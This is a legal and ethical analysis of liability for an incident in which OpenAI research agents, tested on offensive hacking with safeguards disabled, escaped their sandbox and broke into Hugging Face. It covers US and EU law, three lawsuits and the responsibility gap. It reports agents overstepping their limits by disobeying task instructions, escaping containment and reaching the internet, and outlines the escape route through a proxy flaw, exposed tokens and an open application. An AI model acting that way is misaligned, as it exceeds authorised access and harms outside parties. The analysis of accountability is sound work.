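The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The table shows the parts that come closest to covering the July intrusion.

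| Part of section 1030 | Conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent to access |
| (a)(4) | Accessing a computer without authorisation to further a fraud | Knowledge of the access and intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code that damages a computer | Knowledge of the sending and intent to damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intent to access and recklessness about damage |
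| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent to access |

Under (a)(5)(B), the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, but recklessness is enough for the damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it a route to the internet. That may well be reckless, but running a careless test is not the same as intending to enter Hugging Face's servers.

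The CFAA also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff whose information was obtained must prove intentional access, a lack of authorisation and at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Hugging Face would have little trouble showing the losses, since it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, but it would find intent as hard to prove as a prosecutor would.

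California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code, prohibits knowingly accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. Other parts of the act cover copying data and disrupting services. The wording on access fits the July case better than the federal law does, because "causing" access can include starting a program that then gains access, and knowledge is easier to prove than purpose. A manager who knows that her company's agents are entering strangers' computers and lets them continue may be knowingly causing that access, even if she would rather they stopped.

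To be liable, the person running the agent has to know what it is doing. The published evidence shows that OpenAI staff knew before July that agents were reaching the internet and getting into other parts of the company's own network. It does not show that they knew agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the Act's basic offence requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause this kind of harm.

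### Whether an AI agent can "access" a computer

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, was the first federal appeals court to consider whether an AI agent's actions count as access by the company that developed it. Perplexity sells a browser with an assistant that can shop on websites for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to comply. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August.

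Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the assistant was a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers worked out what to click, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

OpenAI could not as easily use Perplexity's argument that the person who uses a tool is responsible for what it accesses, because the July intrusion had no outside user. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set the exam, so under that argument only OpenAI could be responsible.

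But the ruling also creates a problem for anyone suing OpenAI, because it means in effect that an AI agent has no intent for the purposes of the CFAA. One of the judges had raised the question at the hearing, asking, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. Many agents wrote that they were going beyond their task, but if an agent is only a tool, those statements cannot supply the intent that the law requires. A plaintiff has to show that a human being had that intent.

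The judges kept their decision narrow, writing that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The law firm ZwillGen quotes their remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents. The judges did not decide how the law applies when a company's own systems contact the other computer directly, which is closer to what happened in July. They reached the same result under California's section 502, but state courts can interpret state law differently, and both California lawsuits against OpenAI are in state court.

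The decision made some earlier legal advice out of date. On 30 July, Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) cited the lower court's order as a sign that judges in civil cases might focus on the companies that develop and supervise an agent. The order was no longer in effect five days later.

### The Morris worm

Schneier asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, which he describes as another experiment that escaped the lab. The comparison is natural because the worm led to the best-known ruling on the intent required for a hacking conviction.

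In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the early internet. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was and tried to make the worm hard to notice. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but an administrator could keep it out by making the computer falsely report one. Morris therefore had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. This was far too often, and computers at universities, military sites and research centres filled up with copies and crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

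In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court held that the version of the CFAA then in force required prosecutors to prove that Morris intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to cause damage. His argument that he had not meant to damage anything therefore failed. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

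The Morris ruling helps a case against OpenAI in one respect. The court held Morris responsible for entering computers that he had not individually picked. So if somebody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter outside computers in general, it is no defence that nobody there selected Hugging Face.

In United States v. Morris, the court ruled that intent to access other people's computers is enough, even without intent to cause damage. Morris released his program onto a public network because he wanted it to enter those computers, and he misjudged only how fast it would spread. OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them away from other people's computers, and there is no evidence so far that it intended either the access or the damage. The Morris ruling does not help a prosecutor who cannot prove intent to access.

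Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case in which Porsche's remote software update allegedly caused unintended damage to a customer's car. The judge allowed the CFAA claim to proceed. But Porsche, like Morris, had sent its software to the affected machines on purpose.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that the fact is probably true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

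The second condition will be hard to meet. OpenAI had monitoring tools, and its staff investigated the alerts and traced them to the right agents. Their decision in June to let the exam continue looks more like a misjudgement of known facts than an effort to stay ignorant. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if internal messages showed that someone predicted a break-in at another company and was told to drop the subject. No such message is public, but a lawsuit would let the plaintiff demand OpenAI's records.

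Knowledge may also have been spread among several people. The responders knew how the agents were communicating, but the leaders of the incident response did not. Some US courts have added together what different employees knew and attributed the total to the company, most famously in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Other courts have been reluctant to do this when the offence requires intent, because two employees who each knew half the facts may both have acted innocently.

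The law firm Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack, the user is responsible, as with any other tool. If the user gives a vague instruction, responsibility depends on how foreseeable the hacking was. If the agent does something its operator neither authorised nor expected, criminal intent is difficult to prove. The July intrusion looks like the third situation, because OpenAI's instructions were specific and the agents disobeyed them. But the firm says that earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis, and at least the first two were present in OpenAI's case.

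In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order does not create a new crime, and prosecutors must still prove intent. On the public evidence, a CFAA prosecution over the July intrusion would probably fail.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because a documented analysis can be a defence against a claim of recklessness. The same record could also show that a manager knew of the risk, but the advice is still good, since the record is less likely to hurt a company that has considered the danger and contained it.

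### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused a kind of damage for which the law allows compensation. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent.

Foreseeability bears on both the duty of care and its breach. California courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. For OpenAI, it would be enough if a careful company could have foreseen agents leaving the test and breaking into somebody else's computers, even without foreseeing a malicious HDF5 file.

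The programmer seldo argues in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that OpenAI had notice from the ExploitGym paper, which OpenAI researchers co-wrote and which came out on 11 May. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it captured the other 90 through a different vulnerability from the one assigned. This is good evidence that agents ignore the specified route, but weaker evidence that they will attack other companies, since an agent can use an unassigned vulnerability without leaving the exercise. The agents' unauthorised internet access in May and June is more relevant because it showed that the sandbox did not contain them.

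Whether OpenAI was careless also depends on what better precautions would have cost. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing the exam for a week would have cost $300,000 and that a break-in at another company would have done $10 million of damage. Pausing would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that week was above 3%. Before May, a tester might honestly have put the chance below 3%. By July, agents had repeatedly got out, and those warnings would have made such a low estimate much harder to defend.

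California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent. OpenAI's new virtual machines and paging rules would therefore be of limited use to a plaintiff. The auto-review system would be more useful because it already existed and OpenAI chose to run the exam without it.

The biggest obstacle to a negligence claim may be the type of damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Most of Hugging Face's known costs are for investigating and rebuilding. It could argue that the agents damaged its systems, but OpenAI would reply that the machines still worked and that Hugging Face rebuilt them as a precaution. The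 CFAA expressly covers the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it requires intent. Hugging Face could therefore have a good case on fault only in negligence, and a good claim for its costs only under the CFAA.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

The law treats some activities as so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. If testing AI models on offensive hacking belonged in this category, nobody would have to prove what OpenAI knew or that its sandbox was inadequate.

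American courts usually ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a serious risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Testing a frontier model's hacking skills without safeguards is uncommon. Showing that a serious risk would remain despite reasonable care is much harder. Blasting can crack a neighbour's wall even when it is done carefully, but in July, leaving the package proxy out of the test environment would have closed the route that the agents took.

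Evidence that OpenAI could easily have prevented the intrusion supports a negligence claim but undermines a strict liability claim. A plaintiff can plead both, but to win on strict liability would need to persuade the court that models can now escape even a well-built sandbox, which research on sandbox escapes doesn't yet show.

Strict liability would also apply to careful testers, including government bodies. They might test less, and everyone would then know less about what the models can do. Supporters of strict liability could answer that testers who pay for every accident have the strongest reason to invest in better sandboxes. Which effect was larger would probably depend on insurance, because a small laboratory that could not buy it would have to stop testing.

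### The agent as a tool or an employee

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. For example, a delivery company is liable when its driver speeds on a delivery and hits a cyclist. If the same rule applied to AI agents, OpenAI would be liable because its agents broke into Hugging Face while doing the job it had given them. The agents' knowledge would also count as the company's knowledge, which would remove the main obstacle to applying the anti-hacking laws to the company.

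The company cannot be held liable for an AI agent in the way an employer is for an employee, because an employee has to be a person. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant as a tool supports this view.

If a court instead treats the agent as a tool, the agent's actions count as OpenAI's own, as when a factory's machine throws a piece of metal over the fence. This makes it easy to connect OpenAI to the damage. But a tool cannot have knowledge, so any knowledge the law requires must come from OpenAI's staff. A court could create a new rule that combines the two models by treating the agent's recorded reasoning as the operator's knowledge. Arguably, a company that benefits from software that plans like an employee should bear the corresponding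 risk. In a criminal case, however, this rule would be a drastic step because courts would convict people for intentions that no person had.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the non-profit that sued OpenAI in September, alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If the court rejects the idea that software can know something, the allegation about employees and officers remains.

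### California's AB 316

California passed a law in 2025, AB 316, that bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST's complaint relies on this law.

AB 316 bars a company from defending itself by claiming that its AI agent acted on its own, but it leaves other defenses open. If an accounting firm's agent deletes a client's files, for example, the firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that something else destroyed the files, or that the client was partly at fault.

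AB 316 also doesn't remove anything that the plaintiff has to prove. Under section 502, LASST must show that OpenAI knowingly accessed a computer or caused the access. If OpenAI replies that none of its staff knew, it is disputing part of LASST's case, not raising autonomy as a defence. The better reading of AB 316 is that it keeps the knowledge requirement and does not impose strict liability, though a judge might treat OpenAI's reply as the autonomy defence that the law forbids. AB 316 will probably matter more in negligence cases, where a company might otherwise claim that its agent's independent decision broke the link between the company's carelessness and the damage.

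### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A court can sometimes presume the defect or its effect if the technology is too complicated for the claimant to prove it. By 9 December 2026, member states must adopt these rules in national law, which apply to products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

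The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, even without the problem of the date. Only individuals can claim under it, it excludes property and data used purely for professional purposes, and OpenAI had never put the internal research model on the market. The directive could matter in a future case where a product sold to the public, such as a coding agent, destroys someone's family photographs. The claimant would still need to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

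In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive that would have made it easier for claimants to prove negligence in AI cases. Companies harmed by another company's agent therefore still depend on each country's ordinary liability rules.

### The three lawsuits

The table summarises the suits. The claims are allegations, and OpenAI disputes them.

| | LASST | Florida | California |
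|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 1 June 2026, with a request for a temporary injunction on 28 September | 16 November 2026 |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court | Highlands County circuit court | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Defendants | OpenAI | Five OpenAI entities and its chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties |
| Claims | Unfair competition, based partly on section 502 | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict product liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
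| Remedies sought | An injunction, but no damages | Injunctions, damages, penalties and surrender of profits | Injunctions, removal of the nuisance, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |
| OpenAI's reply | The suit is "completely without merit" | It has paused training of its most capable models | The suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified |
| Reported rulings on the merits | None | None | None |

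### LASST and the problem of standing

Courts hear a claim only from someone with a sufficient stake in it, a requirement lawyers call standing. Hugging Face clearly has such a stake, but it is not a party to the suit by LASST, whose computers the agents did not enter. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face did not immediately respond to questions about the suit.

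Section 502 lets only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data bring a civil claim. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use the "unlawful" part to enforce other laws, and LASST uses it to enforce section 502. LASST does not ask for damages because private plaintiffs cannot get them under the Unfair Competition Law.

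LASST still has to show that it lost money or property because of OpenAI's conduct. It alleges that the intrusion forced it to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators, civil society and the public. The best precedent for this is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The state's supreme court held that an organisation can have standing if it spends money to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the money was not spent on the lawsuit itself.

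OpenAI can argue that the doctors' association in the Aetna case was helping members who had to deal with the insurer, while LASST was commenting on an event that affected somebody else. It can also argue that such a group normally explains the legal dangers of new technology, so LASST did not divert any resources. LASST can reply that the Aetna court did not require the work to be outside the organisation's purpose. The outcome may depend on LASST's time sheets and on how much of the work was separate from preparing to sue. LASST has a better chance in a state court than in a federal one, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court took a much stricter view of organisations that base standing on their advocacy spending.

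According to Lotz, LASST bases the alleged violation of section 502 partly on OpenAI's decisions to disable the cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. LASST separately argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, adds that the complaint lists later discoveries, including the activity on RubyGems and on Australian government websites, to show that agents will probably break out again. This matters because courts do not usually grant injunctions against conduct that has ended.

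The injunction might change less than LASST hopes. One part would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, which section 502 already prohibits. If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing in July, the intrusion would not have violated this order either. A second part would bar unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. It could cover how OpenAI tests its models, but a judge would have to make it much more specific before OpenAI could know how to comply.

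If the court dismisses the case for lack of standing, it will not have decided whether OpenAI broke the law, and Hugging Face could still sue. Victims have two years to sue under the CFAA and three under section 502.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida sued before the July intrusion, and its complaint is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. In the complaint, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and makes the other allegations on "information and belief". The strict liability claims concern ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn its users, so they don't address whether running hacking evaluations is a dangerous activity.

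WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 28 September Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. His motion brought the Hugging Face intrusion into the case, citing it as an example of OpenAI's agents going rogue. He also presents calls by Altman and other executives for countries to work together on safety as an admission that the company cannot restrain itself.

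That last argument is weak because a company can sensibly want rules that also bind its competitors without admitting that its own conduct is negligent. The motion also requires a link between an unreleased model's attack on another company and harm to people in Florida, and the remedy is far broader than the intrusion would justify. An order requiring outside approval of tests like ExploitGym would fit the intrusion better.

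A dispute over which court should hear the case has also delayed it. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one of the ten counts depends on a federal law about children's data. Eight days later, Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court, and the federal judge had not decided by late August. The case had probably returned by September, since Florida filed its motion that month in state court. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that the judge has yet to rule on the request.

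### California's suit and public nuisance

Unlike LASST, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without having lost anything, because the Unfair Competition Law allows him to sue on the public's behalf. Some of his claims also do not depend on who knew about the break-in. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive people, and the state does not have to prove intent. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. This may be the state's strongest claim if it can show that specific promises contradicted what staff were seeing at the time.

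Bonta also calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents, but the complaint alleges that it told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

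The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that's accurate, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute target. The episode supports the state's argument that a court order is still necessary, though it cannot show what the company should have foreseen in July.

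The second claim is public nuisance, traditionally brought over problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. The nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the harm must outweigh the social value of the conduct. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

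California's nuisance claim may struggle with the number of people affected. The intrusion harmed one company directly, and even 80 incidents would involve far fewer victims than most successful nuisance cases. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous, but that paint was in a great many houses. Tom's Hardware reports that New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta this August, in a case about users of a mass-market product. California can answer that agents could corrupt software that millions of people depend on, but the court will have to decide how much risk is enough to support a nuisance claim.

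Nuisance law offers a suitable remedy because a judge can order the defendant to remove the danger. The order could require specified sandboxes, outside inspections or limits on certain tests. Damages for the harm in July would not make the next test any safer.

For each violation, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant, or $5,000 from the two named companies together. The total penalty would be modest unless the court counts many violations.

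| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the July attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action in Hugging Face's log | 17,600 | $88 million |

The last row is unrealistic because many of those actions took place before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the number of violations counted does affect the penalty. In New Mexico's case, the jury found 75,000 violations, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million. An order to change its testing or give up profits would probably cost OpenAI more than any total in the table.

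OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and would keep working with the attorney general on standards for the whole industry (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He is right that other laboratories have the same problem, as the incidents at Anthropic show, but this is a poor defence, because a company will find it harder to argue that an escape was unforeseeable if the whole industry knows that agents escape from tests. Mishcon de Reya similarly predicted in July that the next company in OpenAI's position would find it harder to plead surprise.

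## How responsibility divides among the parties

The lawsuits are about OpenAI, but the agents also relied on flaws in JFrog's package proxy, exposed user tokens, an application that a Modal customer had left open, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's servers. Many of the agents were working on exam tasks that may have had no solution.

Calling a party responsible can mean that it caused the harm, was at fault, or has to repair the damage. A driver who swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car has caused damage without being at fault, and may still have to pay for it. A drunk driver who gets home safely was at fault but caused no harm.

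### What each party could have done

The costs in this table are rough estimates, since none of the parties has published any.

| Party | Step that would have helped | Cost | Knowledge beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping the exam paused after 5 July until the proxy offered no way out | Late test results | Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over the proxy in June |
| Hugging Face | Keeping secrets out of its dataset workers and refusing templates | Engineers' time and some lost previews | Its workers opened strangers' files |
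| JFrog | Finding the flaws before the agents did | A long search through a large program | OpenAI reported one flaw on 6 July, but the agents used a different one two days later |
| Owners of the exposed tokens | Keeping tokens out of public files | Minutes | A token works like a password |
| Modal's customer | Requiring a login | Probably less than a day | The application ran any code it received |
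| ExploitGym's authors | Removing or marking doubtful tasks | Expert work on hundreds of tasks | It is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable |

Every party in the table contributed to the harm, but the agents could have caused it without some of them. The agents also relayed requests through the package proxy and a screenshot website, so requiring a login on the Modal application might only have slowed them down. OpenAI reports that agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, before finding the 14 in July, so greater care by one user would not have stopped them. The tokens' owners may not have published them, because a public dataset can contain text that somebody else collected.

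JFrog's software was a more important cause, because a flaw in the proxy gave the agents a way around OpenAI's network controls. But this doesn't make JFrog negligent. There is no sign that anybody had told the company about the flaw, and almost any program that size contains flaws its maker hasn't found.

ExploitGym had little reason to expect that an unsolvable task would lead to a break-in at another company. OpenAI was better placed to notice the problem because it could have searched its own results for tasks that no model had ever solved.

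| Party | Did it cause the harm? | Was it at fault? | What does it owe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, especially from 27 June | Compensation to those its agents harmed |
| Hugging Face | Partly, by letting the intrusion spread | Partly | Warnings and new credentials for affected users |
| JFrog | Yes, by providing the way out | No clear sign of it | Repairs and warnings to customers |
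| Owners of the exposed tokens | Slightly | Slightly, if they published them | Revoking the tokens |
| Modal's customer | Slightly | Yes, in a small way | Closing the application to strangers |
| ExploitGym's authors | Indirectly | Very little | Correcting the test |

### OpenAI's share and Hugging Face's share

OpenAI bears most of the fault because it alone had specific warnings and could have prevented the whole intrusion by keeping its exam switched off. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, count 64 days from the first warning on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the research model. They describe the events as ordinary failures of operation and management, and argue that calling the agents "rogue" helps the company by making the intrusion look unforeseeable.

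Nguyen and colleagues are right to emphasize OpenAI's decisions, but their timeline makes the decision of 27 June look worse than it was. It lists the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under that date, but Wijk and colleagues counted them on a different message board between 8 and 13 July. Nguyen and colleagues also write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions, which is a stronger claim than they need. OpenAI can be at fault for restarting the exam even if nobody there could predict what the agents would do next.

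Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, makes a similar objection in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). He is right that people decided to switch off the safeguards, but his claim that the AI followed its instructions is misleading. The models "were told to hack", as KQED puts it, but nobody told them to break into another company. OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how clearly the prompt set the limits.

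The law professor Gabriel Weil was more sympathetic to OpenAI. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, he doubted that relaxing the safeguards had been unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of the test. But he wrote in the days after OpenAI's first announcement, before the company disclosed the warnings of May and June.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That is probably correct, but it doesn't rule out carelessness.

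Hugging Face was careless too, and it is fair to weigh its carelessness against OpenAI's because OpenAI did not intend the intrusion. A deliberate intruder would not owe less because the victim had poor security. Suppose, using invented figures, that the intrusion cost Hugging Face $10 million and that better separation of secrets would have limited the cost to $2 million. OpenAI alone is to blame for the $2 million. Both companies' mistakes contributed to the other $8 million, and splitting that evenly would bring OpenAI's total to $6 million. OpenAI could reasonably be asked to pay more than half of the $8 million, since it had been warned and Hugging Face apparently had not.

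### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary lift can do both because the lift follows rules that the maker wrote. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote, so it may be unfair to blame either its maker or its operator for what it does.

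Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong target, and the commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine is pointless if it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war.

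The argument seems to fit the July intrusion. Nobody at OpenAI chose the target, and nobody could have predicted the malicious datasets. Punishing the agents would not help Hugging Face.

One reply is that people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular act. A farmer who burns a field on a windy day can't predict whose barn will catch fire, but is still to blame when one does. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. A company that knows it can't reliably control an agent has more reason to keep it away from other people's computers, so the lack of a known way to prevent such incidents doesn't excuse OpenAI.

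How well this reply works depends on when the harm happens. On 8 May, an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the proxy. If that first attempt had led straight to a break-in, OpenAI could have argued more plausibly that it had no reason to expect one. It no longer had that excuse when it restarted the exam on 7 July.

Matthias's standard is also too strict, because engineers can't predict everything that will happen to a bridge either. We ask whether they kept the risk low enough, and if they did, we may call a collapse in an exceptional flood nobody's fault. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2016.

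Another reply is that whoever runs a system can have duties even when they are not to blame. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have expected, because the owner chose to keep the dog. Careful owners can insure themselves more easily than a stranger can avoid the dog, even if the rule seems harsh on them. This reply settles who must repair the damage, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow, who was concerned with deaths that money cannot put right. It does answer most of the important questions about an intrusion in which a company mainly lost time and money.

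### When a customer's agent attacks through a hosted service

Suppose a hotel chain hires an agent from an AI company to keep its room prices competitive. A booking site blocks the agent from reading its prices, so the agent breaks into the site's database. The hotel chain chose the task and what the agent could access. The AI company trained the model, runs it on its own servers, and can monitor it or cut it off.

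The AI company is more likely to have foreseen the risk because it sees how the model behaves for thousands of customers. It may also have easy precautions available, such as the production settings that made break-ins much rarer in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. It would be at fault if it left out similar settings. The hotel would share the fault if it had switched off a review step or ignored a warning.

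If both parties took reasonable care, nobody may be at fault, but the booking site still has costs to cover. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would determine who pays when an AI system does something for which a human could be sued. If neither the user nor an intermediary that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer would be liable, however careful it had been.

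This rule is sensible for hosted services because the developer can spread the cost. If it has a million customers and careful customers' agents cause $2 million of damage a year, it can cover the damage by charging each customer $2 more. The rule also gives the developer a reason to make the model safer. The main difficulty is that the developer holds most of the records, so the booking site and the hotel would need access to them to dispute who was negligent.

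### When nobody controls the model

If the hotel chain downloads an open-weight model and runs the agent on its own computers, the model's developer can't see the attack, stop the agent or recall the model. The chain fully controls whether the agent runs, but may know very little about how the model behaves.

The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger here because the developer, which understood the model best, has no control over it, and the hotel, which does have control, may not understand the risk. The developer can still be at fault for releasing the model without testing it or for hiding what the tests found. It should also expect people to remove safeguards, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. But if it tested carefully and published honest warnings, the hotel alone may be at fault, or nobody may be.

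The hotel should still repair the damage because it ran the agent. This works less well if the operator is a student with no money or a criminal nobody can find. Making the developer pay instead, as the bills might, is harder to justify for a freely released model than for a hosted service. A developer that gives its model away has no customers to spread the cost over, and one in another country may ignore the judgment. Some developers would also stop releasing models, including those that defenders use, such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used.

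A compensation fund may be a better solution. In Britain, motor insurers jointly finance a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI incidents could pay victims when nobody can identify the operator, but lawmakers would have to decide who contributes. Companies that rent out computing power could contribute, although they would then be paying for attacks they could not have detected.

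### Compensation and insurance

There is no public record of OpenAI compensating Hugging Face. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to support cyber defence across the Hugging Face community, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. But The Next Web's headline, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, presents this request as a bill. Delangue also asked for the records of what the agents did. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when eWeek reported on them.

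OpenAI's costs are the best documented. The company told the Black Hat conference that its investigation used three million GPU hours and covered more than seven billion log entries. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, or about $1.30 to $5 per GPU hour.

No insurance payment for the intrusion has been made public. Weil wants to make liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that could never pay for the damage. He would apply the requirement as soon as a company starts using a model internally, and perhaps earlier. That rule would have covered the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

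Insurance could also improve safety. An insurer that charged $5 million a year for a test with a shared package proxy and $1 million for one without would give the developer a reason to remove the proxy. But insurers have little history on which to base such prices, and a flaw in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Weil accepts that some risks are too large to insure, and suggests that courts address them by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, scaled to the catastrophe the company risked. This might deter recklessness, but courts would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen.

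### Reporting duties in the United States

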